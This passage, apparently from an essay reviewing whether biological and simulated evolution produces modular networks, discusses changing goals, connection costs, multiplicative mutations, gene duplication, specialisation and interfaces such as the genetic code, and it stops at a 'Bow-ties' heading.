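Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations. A still simpler made-up case shows how it can work. Suppose a network has two inputs and one output, which is *a* times the first input plus *b* times the second. In one environment, both inputs are 1 and the output should be 1, so any network with a + b = 1 is perfect, including one with both weights at 0.5. In another, the inputs are 1 and −1 and the output should again be 1, so a − b must be 1.

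Only a = 1 and b = 0 works in both environments. This network copies the first input, which is the sub-task the two environments share. It ignores the second input and has no unnecessary links.

A search that makes the smallest sufficient change after each switch finds this solution at the first switch. Starting from a = b = 0, it moves to a = b = 0.5, the nearest perfect network for the first environment. When the environment changes, the nearest perfect network is a = 1 and b = 0, and further switches require no change. In a constant environment, the search would have stayed at a = b = 0.5 because that network already had a perfect score.

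If the second environment had presented the same inputs as the first but required an output of −1, no network would have suited both, and the search would have moved back and forth forever. Similarly, when researchers change the goals at random in full simulations, evolution produces nothing that is still useful after the next change. This is why Alon stressed that the goals must share sub-problems, and why Lipson and colleagues' advice to vary the criteria for every problem is probably too general.

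Frequent switching also helps because selection can't act on future benefits. When the goal changes every 20 generations, a lineage with a modular circuit recovers while its non-modular competitors are still making mistakes, so it leaves more descendants straight away. If the goal changed every 100,000 generations, non-modular circuits would have enough time to displace modular ones between switches.

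The circuits also reached a given level of performance much sooner under changing goals than under a fixed goal, even though they had to change their behaviour every 20 generations. One likely reason is that a design that is a dead end for one goal is usually not a dead end for the next, so after a switch a stuck population can improve again, and it can keep useful sub-circuits as it does.

The modules disappear when the goals stop changing. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) report in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* that modular networks given a constant goal rapidly acquired connections that reduced their modularity but increased their fitness. Flint had argued that training would have almost the same effect on a network that started out modular.

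Modules can also evolve when goals differ between places instead of changing everywhere over time. Kashtan, Parter and colleagues (2009), in *Extinctions in heterogeneous environments and the evolution of modularity*, simulated populations in neighbouring places with different goals. As long as every population survived, each evolved a non-modular network that was close to optimal for its own place. When local populations occasionally died out, modular networks evolved, because immigrants had to adapt quickly to the empty niche and did so mainly by recombining modules from different neighbouring populations.

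### Trouble reproducing the result

In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's experiment with the pattern-recognising networks. Wentworth mentored the project, and Callum McDougall collected the team's posts in *Selection Theorems* (2022). Their networks were not modular, whether the goal was fixed or alternated. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and how the program chose parents made no difference.

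The team described the replication as mostly failed, because it wasn't exact. They had left out the logic circuits and chosen parents by a simpler method than Kashtan and Alon's. But they argued, reasonably, that such details shouldn't matter if changing goals are a general cause of modularity in nature.

They suggested that evolution may have adapted to the switch between those two particular goals. A tangled network that solves one task may happen to be only a couple of changes away from solving the other. If the same two goals keep alternating, selection can find that network, which may handle this switch even better than a modular one. A modular network would have the advantage only when the goal changed in a new way. The team therefore proposed drawing each new goal from a large set of goals that share the same sub-tasks, and never using one twice.

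They also acknowledged that their algorithm might have been unable to find modular solutions. Starting a population from a hand-built modular network could distinguish the two explanations. If evolution replaced it with a non-modular network that coped better with the switch, the first explanation would be right. If the modular network took over, the problem would be that the algorithm had trouble finding such networks.

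Another possible explanation is how mutations change the strength of a connection. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) compares mutations that add a random number to the strength with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. If a mutation adds or subtracts around 0.1, a connection with strength 0.01 will probably become much stronger, but multiplying it by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 leaves it between 0.005 and 0.015. Under multiplication, weak connections tend to stay weak, and a connection of exactly zero stays at zero. With goals in which particular inputs affected particular outputs, multiplication produced modules and addition generally did not. Friedlander and colleagues consider multiplication the better model of biological mutations. Two simulations with the same changing goals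 could therefore give opposite results because they use different mutation rules.

Simulations of gene networks also give mixed results. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes simulated hosts and parasites whose target patterns of gene activity kept alternating. It reports no increase in modularity for any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest. Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner had earlier found that modularity rose when networks had to produce two partly overlapping patterns. But their networks faced both targets at once rather than in turn, and the two models differed in how they represented gene activity and disturbances. Goodman and Feldman (2016), in *Stochastically varying environments promote evolution of modularity and hierarchy*, report that random environmental variation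 favours modules in simulated bacterial metabolism.

Changing goals can produce modules in a simulation, but not reliably. The results depend on how mutation works, how the goals vary and probably how hard the modular solution is to find.

### Bacteria in constant and changing habitats

Alon's laboratory looked for quantitative evidence on how realistic these simulations were in 2007, though Wentworth wrote in 2019 that he had seen none. If changing goals cause modularity, bacteria from changeable habitats should have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria from stable ones.

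Parter and colleagues sorted 117 species into six classes and ranked the classes by how variable they judged the habitats to be:

| Class, from most constant to most variable | Species |
|---|---|
| Obligate (cannot live without a host) | 35 |
| Specialised (e.g. hot vents on the sea floor) | 5 |
| Aquatic | 4 |
| Facultative (live in hosts and outside) | 42 |
| Multiple (live in several kinds of habitat) | 28 |
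| Terrestrial (live in soil) | 3 |

Modularity rose with habitat variability (correlation 0.63). Only 12 species belonged to the specialised, aquatic and terrestrial classes, so the result is mostly a contrast between bacteria that depend entirely on a host and those that don't.

Bacteria in variable habitats also have larger networks, which could affect the score. When Parter and colleagues reduced every network to 60 chemicals, the correlation was still 0.59. But it fell to 0.24 when they adjusted statistically for the networks' original size. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in the score that habitat accounts for, which was about 40% before the adjustment and about 6% of the variation that remained after it.

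A comparison of *E. coli* with its close relative *Buchnera* suggests how constant conditions might remove modules. *E. coli* produces a chemical called AICAR through two separate pathways, one that makes the amino acid histidine and one that makes purines, which are components of DNA. When its surroundings supply histidine or purines, it can shut down the pathway it doesn't need. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and constantly makes histidine for them, so it can rely on the histidine pathway for AICAR, and the two pathways have partly merged. However, *Buchnera* has lost many genes that its sheltered life made unnecessary, so the merging may have been a side effect of gene loss rather than an improvement.

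In *The evolution of modularity in bacterial metabolic networks*, Kreimer, Borenstein and colleagues (2008) extended the search to more than 300 species. Bacteria that live inside other organisms' cells, and pathogens that infect only mammals, had less modular networks than bacteria with a wider range of niches. Pathogens that alternate between two hosts, such as an insect and a mammal, had relatively modular ones. This fits the idea that changing goals favour modularity, but they also found that network size strongly affected modularity. Their reconstruction of ancestral networks suggested that modularity usually declined over time, which they attributed partly to specialisation and partly to new reactions at the edges of the network.

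### Larger samples and newer data

Network size accounted for most of the trend in a larger study. Zhou and Nakhleh (2012), in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, analysed 1,021 species, including 806 microbes that they could sort by habitat. Modularity again rose with habitat variability, but so did the number of enzymes. The correlation between modularity and the number of enzymes was 0.85, even though Zhou and Nakhleh had normalised the modularity score, which should have removed the effect of size.

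Zhou and Nakhleh then compared only species with similar numbers of enzymes. Habitat had a significant effect in four of the 16 groups with enough species to compare. Zhou and Nakhleh concluded that controlling for the number of enzymes may remove most of the apparent effect. Some of it may be real, since chance alone would produce about one significant result among 16 groups at the usual threshold.

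They also pointed out that the causation could be reversed. If modular metabolism helps a species adapt to new surroundings, modular species will spread into more habitats. The studies would then find modular bacteria in variable habitats even if the variability had not made them modular.

The most damaging result came from repeating the original analysis with newer data. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, examined 115 of Parter and colleagues' 117 species, leaving out one that isn't a bacterium and one with no network in the database. Modularity rose with habitat variability when the analysis used an early version of the list of metabolic reactions (a rank correlation of 0.31), but the correlation was −0.03 with an updated list.

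The update had increased the average number of chemicals in a network by 59% and the average number of links by 69%. For bacteria in variable habitats, an unusually large share of the new links joined chemicals already in the network, which tends to blur boundaries between modules. For bacteria in the most constant habitats, the update more often added whole new pathways, which can act as extra modules. Takemoto suspects that the original correlation arose because biochemists' knowledge was incomplete in different ways for the two kinds of bacteria.

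The two critical studies reach different conclusions about whether the trend exists, probably because their networks represented different things. In Zhou and Nakhleh's networks the nodes were enzymes, and modularity increased with size. In Takemoto's main analysis the nodes were chemicals, and modularity had almost no relation to size. The trend appeared only where modularity increased with size, as one would expect if size were the main cause. Takemoto says Zhou and Nakhleh found no correlation with habitat, which slightly overstates their result.

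Takemoto also looked at growth conditions in 383 species. Networks were slightly less modular in bacteria that require oxygen, and in bacteria that grow at very high temperatures, than in others. Takemoto's later paper, *Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity* (2015), also found no general effect of habitat in flies and mammals.

Habitat could still have an influence, as Takemoto acknowledges. The six classes are crude, and some species may be in the wrong one. Zhou and Nakhleh point out, for example, that Parter and colleagues' way of dividing host-associated bacteria puts a free-living marine species among those that can't live without a host. Random errors of this kind would tend to hide a real correlation. But the bacterial data no longer clearly support the simulations, and citing the 2007 result without the later ones would be a mistake.

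### Many environments in one lifetime

Even a strong correlation with habitat would not have shown that bacteria evolved as Kashtan and Alon's circuits did. When the goal switched, mutation and selection had to rewire the circuits over several generations. *E. coli* can respond to a change in food without mutating, because it carries genes for several pathways and switches them on and off. A bacterium might have modules because it needs all those abilities at once, not because its ancestors needed to evolve quickly.

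Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011), in *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, tested this possibility with computer models of metabolism. They defined a module as a set of reactions whose rates always stay in a fixed ratio, like steps on a production line with no exits. Starting from a working network, they repeatedly made small random changes to its list of reactions, keeping each change only if the network could still make everything a cell needs to grow in a given set of environments. This gave them random samples of working networks, with no selection for fast adaptation.

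The networks had 831 reactions each, the same number as a standard model of *E. coli*. The environments differed only in which carbon source, such as a particular sugar, was available. Networks that had to work in more environments, up to the maximum of 89, contained more modules, and more of their reactions belonged to a module. In samples of networks that worked in all 89, about 74% of the modules consisted entirely of reactions from a single known pathway.

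Adapting to new nutrients might create modules because a cell that must live on a new sugar needs a series of reactions to turn that sugar into something it already uses. If each step feeds only the next, all the steps run in proportion and form a module. The modules that appeared in versatile networks did mostly process nutrients or closely related chemicals.

Samal and colleagues can therefore explain modules as a by-product of being able to do many things. This can't fully explain *E. coli*, whose metabolism was significantly more modular than even their most versatile random networks. Selection for fast adaptation might account for the rest, but so might any other factor missing from the random samples.

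### Does an organism match its environment?

Wentworth concluded that "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment". One of his examples is chemotaxis, the way bacteria swim towards some chemicals and away from others. Different bacteria need to follow different chemicals and make different trade-offs between speed and energy. They have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. The receptors can be swapped while the rest of the system keeps working, so the boundaries between components lie where the requirements change.

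His other example is organs. A new environment may offer different food without changing how an animal has to breathe, or require a different way of moving without affecting digestion. Guts and lungs can then evolve separately. This is plausible but harder to test, since organs might also be separate because a surface for absorbing food needs a different shape from one for absorbing oxygen.

Wentworth's counterexample is the ribosome, which builds proteins in every cell and whose task hardly varies between environments. He argues that it is non-modular as a result, and that most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. This is too strong for the ribosome as a whole, because it has two large subunits with different jobs. One reads the messenger RNA and the other joins amino acids together. His description applies better to the many smaller pieces within each subunit.

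The ribosome also shows that it matters what has to vary. Wentworth expects modules where sub-goals vary and tangles where they are static. But in the worked example, the sub-tasks never change. The circuit always needs X XOR Y and Z XOR W, and only the way it must combine them changes. The experiment therefore gives reason to expect a module around each constant sub-task, but not modules inside it. The ribosome fits this pattern fairly well. It does a constant job for cells whose other requirements vary, it is clearly separate from most of the cell's machinery, and its insides are tangled.

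Parter and colleagues found a similar pattern within metabolism. Energy metabolism, which all the bacteria need in every environment, is less modular than the parts that make amino acids and vitamins. Comparing parts of the same network avoids some of the problems of comparing species. But many other pathways begin and end in energy metabolism, so it would be densely connected under any theory.

Wentworth's conclusion is hard to test without a way to measure an environment's modularity before looking at the organism. The habitat studies ranked environments by how much they varied, not by whether their changes preserved shared sub-tasks, so they tested Lipson and colleagues' prediction more directly than Kashtan and Alon's. The AI Safety Camp team proposed calling a change of goal modular if there is a good network for each goal and the two networks differ only within one module. A reader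 replied that a network often needs only about a tenth of its adjustable numbers to do a task. Treating that tenth as the module would make any change of goal count as modular.

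## Can modules evolve when the goal stays fixed?

Some modules do jobs that hardly change. The genes that mark out the segments of a fruit fly embryo, for example, form a robust module and seem to work similarly in many animals that otherwise build their segments differently. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, think it unlikely that this module survives because the demands on a fly's segments still fluctuate in a modular way. Biologists have therefore also looked for mechanisms that could produce modules when the goal is constant.

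### A penalty on links

Links in living networks, such as nerve fibres, take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay the signals they carry. The founders of neuroscience had already suggested that selection to reduce material, energy use and delay might produce modules as a side effect. Clune and colleagues tested this idea in simulated evolution, using Kashtan and Alon's pattern-recognition task but keeping the goal at "left and right" (an object on each half of the eight-pixel grid) for 25,000 generations.

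Each population contained 1,000 networks. The pixels fed into three layers of up to eight, four and two nodes, followed by a single output. A network's performance was the share of the 256 possible patterns that it classified correctly. Fifty runs selected for performance alone, and another 50 also selected for low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of a network's links. The program considered cost in only a quarter of its comparisons between networks, so that performance mattered more.

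| | Performance only | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right pixels in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "left and right" to "left or right" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "left or right" to "left and right" | 222.5 | 12 |

The penalty improved performance, probably because networks with fewer links have fewer numbers for evolution to get right. In a separate test, shown in the last two rows, Clune and colleagues took networks that had solved one task perfectly and switched them to the other. Networks that had evolved with the penalty remained under it, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of their structure from that of continued pressure to stay simple.

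Networks with little wiring tend to be modular on this task because handling the two halves of the input separately takes fewer links. If all eight nodes in the first layer receive input from all eight pixels, the layer has 64 links. If four nodes deal only with the left half and four only with the right, it has 32. The network can still do the task because it doesn't have to combine information from the two halves until the end. Clune and colleagues found perfect networks at many levels of modularity, but those with the least wiring were modular. Selection for performance alone doesn't favour these over the other perfect networks.

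Any reduction in the number of links would produce some of the rise in Q. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, generated random networks of ten nodes and found an average Q of 0.28 for those with 20 links and 0.14 for those with 50. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that doesn't divide into halves, reporting whether any four pixels were black. The penalty raised Q there too, though not as far as on the original task.

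Whether the left and right pixels end up in different modules is therefore better evidence than the score. Without the penalty, no run separated them. With it, 39% of the runs produced a network whose modules were functional as well as structural: one node always computed the correct answer for the left half, and another did so for the right.

Networks also became modular when the cost depended on the number of links instead of their length, but not when the program replaced the cost with a random number. In these networks, mutations that favoured losing links did not replace selection against them. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a link as to add one neither reduced the number of links nor produced modules.

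### Modules inside modules

A penalty on links can also produce a hierarchy, in which small modules combine into larger ones. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) gave networks eight inputs and a task that an engineer would solve in three stages. The first stage takes the inputs in neighbouring pairs and outputs 1 for each pair in which both are 1. The second applies XOR to those four results, two at a time. The last outputs 1 if both remaining results are 1. For the inputs 00 11 01 11, the stages give 0 1 0 1, then 1 1, then 1. Only the final answer affected a network's score, so networks could reach it in another way.

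Networks that evolved without a penalty tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer. Networks that evolved with one were more modular and hierarchical, solved the task in fewer generations, and had nodes that computed many more of the intermediate results.

Mengistu and colleagues then ran evolution with penalties on both links and modularity. The resulting networks had a Q as low as that of networks evolved for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical, computed more of the intermediate results, and adapted faster to a new task. A network with a low Q can therefore still contain parts with distinct jobs, so Q can fail to detect the kind of module that is closest to an abstraction layer.

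The result is less informative about hierarchy itself. The hierarchy measure depends on how much nodes differ in the share of the network they can influence, and random networks with few links also tend to score highly. Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that having few links might explain some or all of the faster adaptation.

### Are links expensive enough?

Wentworth doubts that connection costs are the main cause of modularity in biology. He argues that if they were a tight constraint, organisms would spend a large part of their resources on connections. The human brain may do so, but most organisms probably don't. Bacteria, for example, need so few copies of their signalling molecules that producing them takes few resources. He also argues that modules won't appear if either the cost of connections or their benefit overwhelms the other, and that something as widespread as modularity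 should have a cause that doesn't depend on such a delicate balance.

The argument that links use too few resources for selection to act on them is weaker than it looks. Total use would also be low if selection had already removed most of the unnecessary links. Selection can also act on very small disadvantages. In a population of many millions, such as a bacterial one, it can remove a useless link that reduces the number of offspring by one in a million.

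Connections can also have disadvantages besides using energy and materials. Clune and colleagues suggest that an extra step in a signalling pathway may delay an urgent response, and that a protein has limited surface for others to bind to. They present these as hypotheses for future work, and a simulation cannot show that bacteria face such disadvantages.

The evidence is better for brains. Clune and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that nervous systems keep their total wiring short, either by having few long connections or by placing neurons close to those they connect with. Only the shortage of long connections bears directly on modules. Good placement shows that selection favours shorter wiring, but it can shorten the wiring of any network, modular or not. Mengistu and colleagues call the strength of selection on wiring an open question.

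Clune and colleagues got similar results when the program considered cost in every comparison instead of a quarter of them, and Mengistu and colleagues found the same at 25%, 50% and 100% of comparisons. This seems to answer Wentworth's point about the delicate balance, but the program compares networks in a way that protects performance. Suppose one network gets every answer right with 50 links and another gets 98% right with 20. When only performance counts, the first wins. When cost counts too, neither wins, because each is better in one respect, and the program keeps whichever is less like the rest of the population.

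In an organism, benefits and drawbacks combine into a single number of offspring. If each percentage point of correct answers adds 1% more offspring and each link reduces offspring by 0.1%, the smaller network gains 3% from having fewer links and loses 2% from giving fewer correct answers, so it has more offspring. If each link reduces offspring by only 0.01%, the gain shrinks to 0.3% and the larger network has more. The experiments varied how often the penalty for links applied, but not its size relative to the benefit of correct answers, which is the subject of Wentworth's objection.

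Even so, the range of suitable costs may be wide. Selection will remove a useless link if its cost is large enough for selection to act on, and will keep a necessary link if its cost is smaller than its benefit. If losing a necessary link means 10% fewer offspring, and selection can act on differences as small as 0.001%, any cost between those two values, a ten-thousandfold range, will have the same effect. The exact cost matters mainly for links with small benefits, though a tangled network may contain many of these. Connection costs are therefore a credible cause of modules in brains, but this is unproven for bacteria.

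### Mutations that let links fade

Modules can evolve on a fixed task without any penalty if mutations multiply the strengths of links instead of adding to them. A network with two links shows how. Friedlander and colleagues gave it the fitness

F = −(x + y − 1)²

where x and y are the strengths of the links. Any pair of strengths that adds up to 1 is perfect, so selection doesn't favour 1 and 0 over 0.5 and 0.5.

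Suppose both links start at 0.5, and one kind of mutation adds or subtracts 0.05 while another multiplies by 1.1 or 0.9. At 0.5, both kinds change a link by 0.05. But once a link has weakened to 0.02, it would take about ten additions to bring it back to 0.5, compared with 34 increases of 10%.

When mutations multiply a link's strength, the link can keep weakening, to 0.002 and then 0.0002, with hardly any effect on fitness. It has much less room to strengthen, because the strengths of the two links must still add up to 1. Populations therefore spend most of their time with one link near 0 and the other near 1. With additive mutations, by contrast, populations in Friedlander and colleagues' simulations spread out along the whole line of perfect solutions.

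Losing links produces modules only if the goal is separable. Friedlander and colleagues showed this with networks in which signals affect a middle layer, and the middle layer affects the outputs. In the simplest separable goal, the first output should equal the first signal, s₁, and the second output should equal the second signal, s₂. A tangled network can do this perfectly, as in the following made-up case, where u₁ and u₂ are the middle nodes and v₁ and v₂ the outputs:

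u₁ = s₁ − s₂
u₂ = s₂
v₁ = u₁ + u₂
v₂ = u₂

The second signal reaches the first output by two routes, and the two contributions cancel. If b is the strength with which s₂ reduces u₁, and a is the strength of the link from u₂ to v₁, then

v₁ = s₁ + (a − b) s₂

Both a and b start at 1, but the network works equally well whenever they are equal. If both fall to zero, it splits into two separate chains.

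Links a and b can't both fade in a single mutation, because each mutation changes only one link. If b falls to 0.9 while a is still 1, a tenth of the second signal leaks into the first output until a falls too. Selection that rejected even slightly imperfect networks would block this route. This is consistent with what Friedlander and colleagues found, that modules don't evolve when selection is too strict.

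The result bears on Flint's counting argument. If the first set of links scrambles the signals without losing information, some second set can unscramble them. Nearly all perfect networks are therefore tangled, and the modular ones are a vanishingly small fraction, like the thin surface Flint described. Simulated evolution ended among the tangled networks when mutations were additive, as Flint would expect, but it found the modular ones when mutations were multiplicative, even though the score still measured only performance.

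When every output depended on every signal, the networks lost links but did not divide into modules. A network with three signals, three middle nodes and three outputs has 18 possible links. Evolution removed six of them, the most that a network can lose and still meet such a goal perfectly. When each output depends on a different signal, a network can lose 12 links and still meet the goal perfectly.

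Multiplication is probably the more realistic rule. How tightly two molecules bind depends exponentially on the energy of the bonds between them, and mutations change that energy by roughly additive amounts, so they multiply the binding strength. But the evidence that multiplication produces modules comes from simple linear models. Friedlander and colleagues couldn't think of a way to test it on organisms, because nobody can make an organism's mutations add to binding strength instead of multiplying it. Multiplication also can't create a link where there was none, but real genomes do acquire new links.

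Fading links produced modules here, while frequent removal of links in the experiments by Clune and colleagues did not. The models differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that mutations in those experiments removed a link all at once. When a link weakens gradually, the rest of the network has time to compensate.

### Copied genes

After an accidental gene duplication like the one behind the fungal proton pump, the new copy's protein at first binds to the same partners as the original, so a group of proteins that share partners becomes more densely linked. The copies then diverge as each loses some of its links. Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde proposed in 2008 that this process can make cellular networks modular without selection for modules. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* lists duplication among the explanations in which modularity is a side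 effect with no direct advantage.

However, duplication copies links between modules as well as links within them, so its effect on modularity depends on which genes are duplicated. Two triangles joined by one link have a Q of about 0.36. If a corner without the joining link is duplicated in each triangle, each module has five internal links, one link still joins the modules, and Q rises to 0.41. Duplicating the two joined corners instead results in four links between the modules, and Q falls to 0.21.

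*In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* considers whether duplication could explain why the protein interaction networks it analyses are significantly more modular than randomly rewired versions, even though their modules have little biological significance. To test whether duplication could produce such a structure, the researchers grew an artificial network from a single linked pair of nodes. At each of 300 steps, they duplicated a randomly chosen node, then removed links until the copy and the original shared 90% of them. If real protein networks got their modules this way, those modules need not correspond to any job in the cell.

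The modules in another yeast network do match functions. *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity* examines transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off, and the genes they control. A program divided this network into 18 modules with a Q of 0.50, and the broadest divisions corresponded to processes such as metabolism and protein synthesis. Many small patterns in the network probably arose by duplication. In one, two transcription factors control the same two genes, as they would if a factor controlling both genes had been duplicated. But a match with function doesn't show that duplication alone produced the modules, since selection also influences which copies and links survive.

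Evolution might also copy a whole working module. *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* simulates networks that occasionally replicate part of their structure. Each replication temporarily worsened the network's performance. Small networks recovered quickly but large ones took longer, so a new module might not survive long enough to become useful. The copies all did similar tasks, so the simulation is a better model of repeated parts than of organs as different as a heart and a liver.

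### Several kinds of cell from one set of genes

A body needs its genes to behave differently in different places. Nerve cells and liver cells carry the same genes, and both use the ones that keep any cell alive, but each also needs genes that the other keeps switched off. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner call this specialisation and argue that it can produce modules even if the environment never changes.

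In their main simulations, ten genes switched one another on or off until the network settled into a stable pattern. For the first 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one particular pattern. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could also settle into a second pattern from a different starting point. Five genes had to be in the same state in both patterns, while the other five had to change.

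Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations. In one example, Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39. Genes with constant states tended to form one module, and genes whose states changed tended to form another. The increase in modularity lasted for at least 10,000 further generations under the same selection. A third pattern, which divided the genes into smaller groups, raised modularity again.

This happens because links between the two groups cause mistakes. Suppose a gene has to be on in both patterns. Two other constant genes each push it towards "on" with strength 1, and a gene from the changing group pushes it towards "off" with strength 3. In the first pattern the changing gene is off, so the total is 2 and the gene comes on. In the second pattern the changing gene is on, so the total is −1 and the gene wrongly switches off. Selection acts against this link immediately, because the organism needs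 both patterns within one lifetime.

Modularity did not increase when the second pattern reversed the state of every gene, although the networks learned to produce both patterns. All the genes had to change together, so selection had no separate groups to isolate from each other.

*Emergence and maintenance of functional modules in signaling pathways* (Soyer, 2007) reports a similar result with simulated signalling proteins. Two signals at first acted through the same receptor, and selection constantly favoured a separate response to each. The pathways easily split in two, one for each signal. They stayed separate only as long as mutations rarely created new interactions between existing proteins, because the simulation neither penalised such interactions nor weakened them over time.

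### Mixing two genomes

Sex may favour modules because each child inherits a mixture of its parents' genomes. Suppose that a trait depends on five instructions that work only in combination, in a genome of 100 instructions. A child receives the beginning of one parent's genome and the end of the other's, and the switch can occur at any of the 99 gaps between instructions. If the five instructions are next to each other, only four of the 99 switches separate them. If they are at positions 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the number rises to 80. When the parents have incompatible versions of the trait, it will then fail in many of their children.

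Friedlander and colleagues list robustness to such mixing among the proposed advantages of modularity. In 2006, Dusan Misevic, Charles Ofria and Richard Lenski reported evidence for it from digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The instructions for each trait were closer together in sexual populations than in asexual ones, and overlapped less with the instructions for other traits. Potter's simulated creatures, by contrast, had independent genes from the start.

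This pressure arises only if the parents differ in the relevant instructions, since exchanging identical pieces changes nothing. It also acts mainly on the order of instructions in the genome. Neighbouring genes on a chromosome need not interact much, so a genome that is modular in this sense could still build a non-modular network.

### Does the task have to be separable?

Espinosa-Soto compared specialisation directly with sparseness, which means having few of the possible links. To remove the automatic effect of sparseness on Q, he took each network's Q, subtracted the average Q of shuffled networks with the same number of links, and divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled networks' scores. A result of 0 means that a network is no more modular than its shuffled versions are on average.

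In ten-gene networks with about 30 of the 100 possible links, average modularity was −0.14 when selection favoured one pattern and rose to 2.57 when a second pattern was added. In networks where mutation kept about 70 links in place, adding the second pattern still raised the average, from 0.07 to 1.29, and the networks didn't lose links as they became modular. When selection favoured just one pattern, changing the mutation rate so that networks had fewer links did not make them more modular, and the average went from −0.44 to −0.63.

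Espinosa-Soto concludes that sparseness is neither necessary nor sufficient for modules in these networks, but that it strengthens the effect of specialisation. This is compatible with the results on connection costs, because his single pattern had no separate sub-tasks, while Clune and colleagues' main task had a left half and a right half.

He also examined 12 networks that control development in plants and animals, from flower formation to the specialisation of immune cells in mammals. All 12 were more modular than their shuffled versions, though one only slightly. If each network were equally likely to be above or below average, all 12 would be above it about once in 4,000 times. All these networks can produce several patterns of gene activity, as specialisation would require, but he did not compare them with networks that produce only one.

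Most of these mechanisms need a task with separable parts. Multiplicative mutations and a penalty on links both remove links that a network doesn't need, but the remaining links form functional modules only if some parts of the task don't depend on others. Specialisation needs groups of genes that must change independently, and recombination needs traits that can work independently. Duplication is the exception because it can act on any network, but its modules won't necessarily have a particular function.

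None of the mechanisms makes modules the default for search in general. Clune and colleagues used a separable task and a penalty on links, but 44% of their runs still did not put the left and right pixels in different modules. Modules may be close to a default for organisms, because animals and plants need many kinds of cell and most mutations probably change the strength of molecular interactions multiplicatively. A typical genetic algorithm evolves a network for one fixed goal, with additive mutations and no penalty on links, so it is not surprising that the network usually lacks modules.

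## Does evolution build abstraction layers that people can understand?

Organisms are probably modular for several reasons, but Flint's reply to his critic was about what people can do with the modules. He wanted parts that people can build on while ignoring their insides, which requires a simple and accurate account of each part. A builder needs to know about the few interactions that cross a module's boundary, but the definition of a module leaves those out.

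### Interfaces

Software engineers call the rules for such interactions an interface. Calcott gives the example of a piece of software that sorts words. Its interface is that it takes a list of words and returns it in alphabetical order, and its implementation is the sorting method it uses. A programmer can replace the method with a faster one, and the rest of the program will still work because the interface hasn't changed.

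Calcott points out that modules have two uses, isolating changes and allowing reuse, and that reuse is harder to achieve. For example, a module that sorts text depends on how letters are stored as numbers, and several numbering schemes exist. If one program uses the module, it only has to suit that program's scheme. If many programs use it, the programmers must agree on a scheme, or the module must detect each scheme and translate. A module can therefore isolate changes very well and still not be reusable elsewhere.

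Biologists who define modules by low pleiotropy are describing isolation, since two sets of traits could count as separate modules just because they have nothing to do with each other. A software module can change while still working with the modules it connects to, which is harder to achieve. Calcott notes that Marie Csete and John Doyle are among the few biologists to have stressed this. They call interfaces "protocols" and consider them much more important to biological complexity than modules. They use the analogy of Lego, where children can build almost anything because every brick snaps onto the others in the same way.

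Kirschner and Gerhart have a related idea called weak linkage, in which one process starts another with a simple signal that carries little information about what the second should do, much as a standard socket supplies power to any appliance. Calcott explains why this might matter to a blind search. Suppose a set of genes switches on whenever a certain sequence of eight DNA letters lies next to it. One in 65,536 random stretches of eight letters would match, so mutation can easily put the genes to a new use. If the genes needed three such sequences in fixed positions, only about one in 280 trillion would match. Search may therefore reuse processes with simple triggers more often than others, even though nobody needs to understand them.

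### The best candidates

The genetic code is probably the best example of an abstraction layer in biology. A cell reads messenger RNA three letters at a time, and each of the 64 possible triplets stands for one of 20 amino acids or for the end of the protein. Nearly all organisms use the same code. Companies have been able to make human insulin in bacteria since the early 1980s because bacteria translate the triplets into the same amino acids as human cells do.

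The genetic code table fits on one page, and people know its exceptions. For example, in human mitochondria, one of the usual stop signals codes for an amino acid. The table is also not enough for engineers who want to put a human gene into bacteria. Human genes contain interruptions that our cells cut out but bacteria can't, so engineers have to supply a version without them.

The machinery that implements the table is less regular than the table itself. About 20 enzymes attach the amino acids to the adaptor molecules that read the triplets. The enzymes recognise their adaptors by different features, and no short rule covers them all. By Flint's definitions, the code together with its table is an abstraction layer but not a comprehensible artefact.

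Energy carriers are another good candidate. Cells make a small molecule called ATP using energy from sugar, fat or sunlight, and use it to contract muscles, pump salts and build proteins. These processes don't depend on where the energy came from. Almost any trace of food or microbes contains ATP, so hygiene inspectors test kitchen surfaces with a firefly enzyme that glows when ATP is present. Modules exchange ATP, and it is not itself a module, which fits Csete and Doyle's emphasis on protocols.

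The third candidate is a gene that starts a whole developmental programme. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on a mouse gene for eye development in the developing legs and other parts of fruit flies. The flies grew extra fly eyes there, because the mouse gene only triggered eye development and the fly's own genes determined how the eye was built. Developmental biologists call such a signal permissive, as opposed to an instructive signal, which determines what the later steps do. Calcott sees something like the division between interface and implementation, because the later steps can evolve while the signal stays the same. But the signal works only in some tissues, so "this gene makes an eye" is less accurate than the table of triplets.

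### Bow-ties

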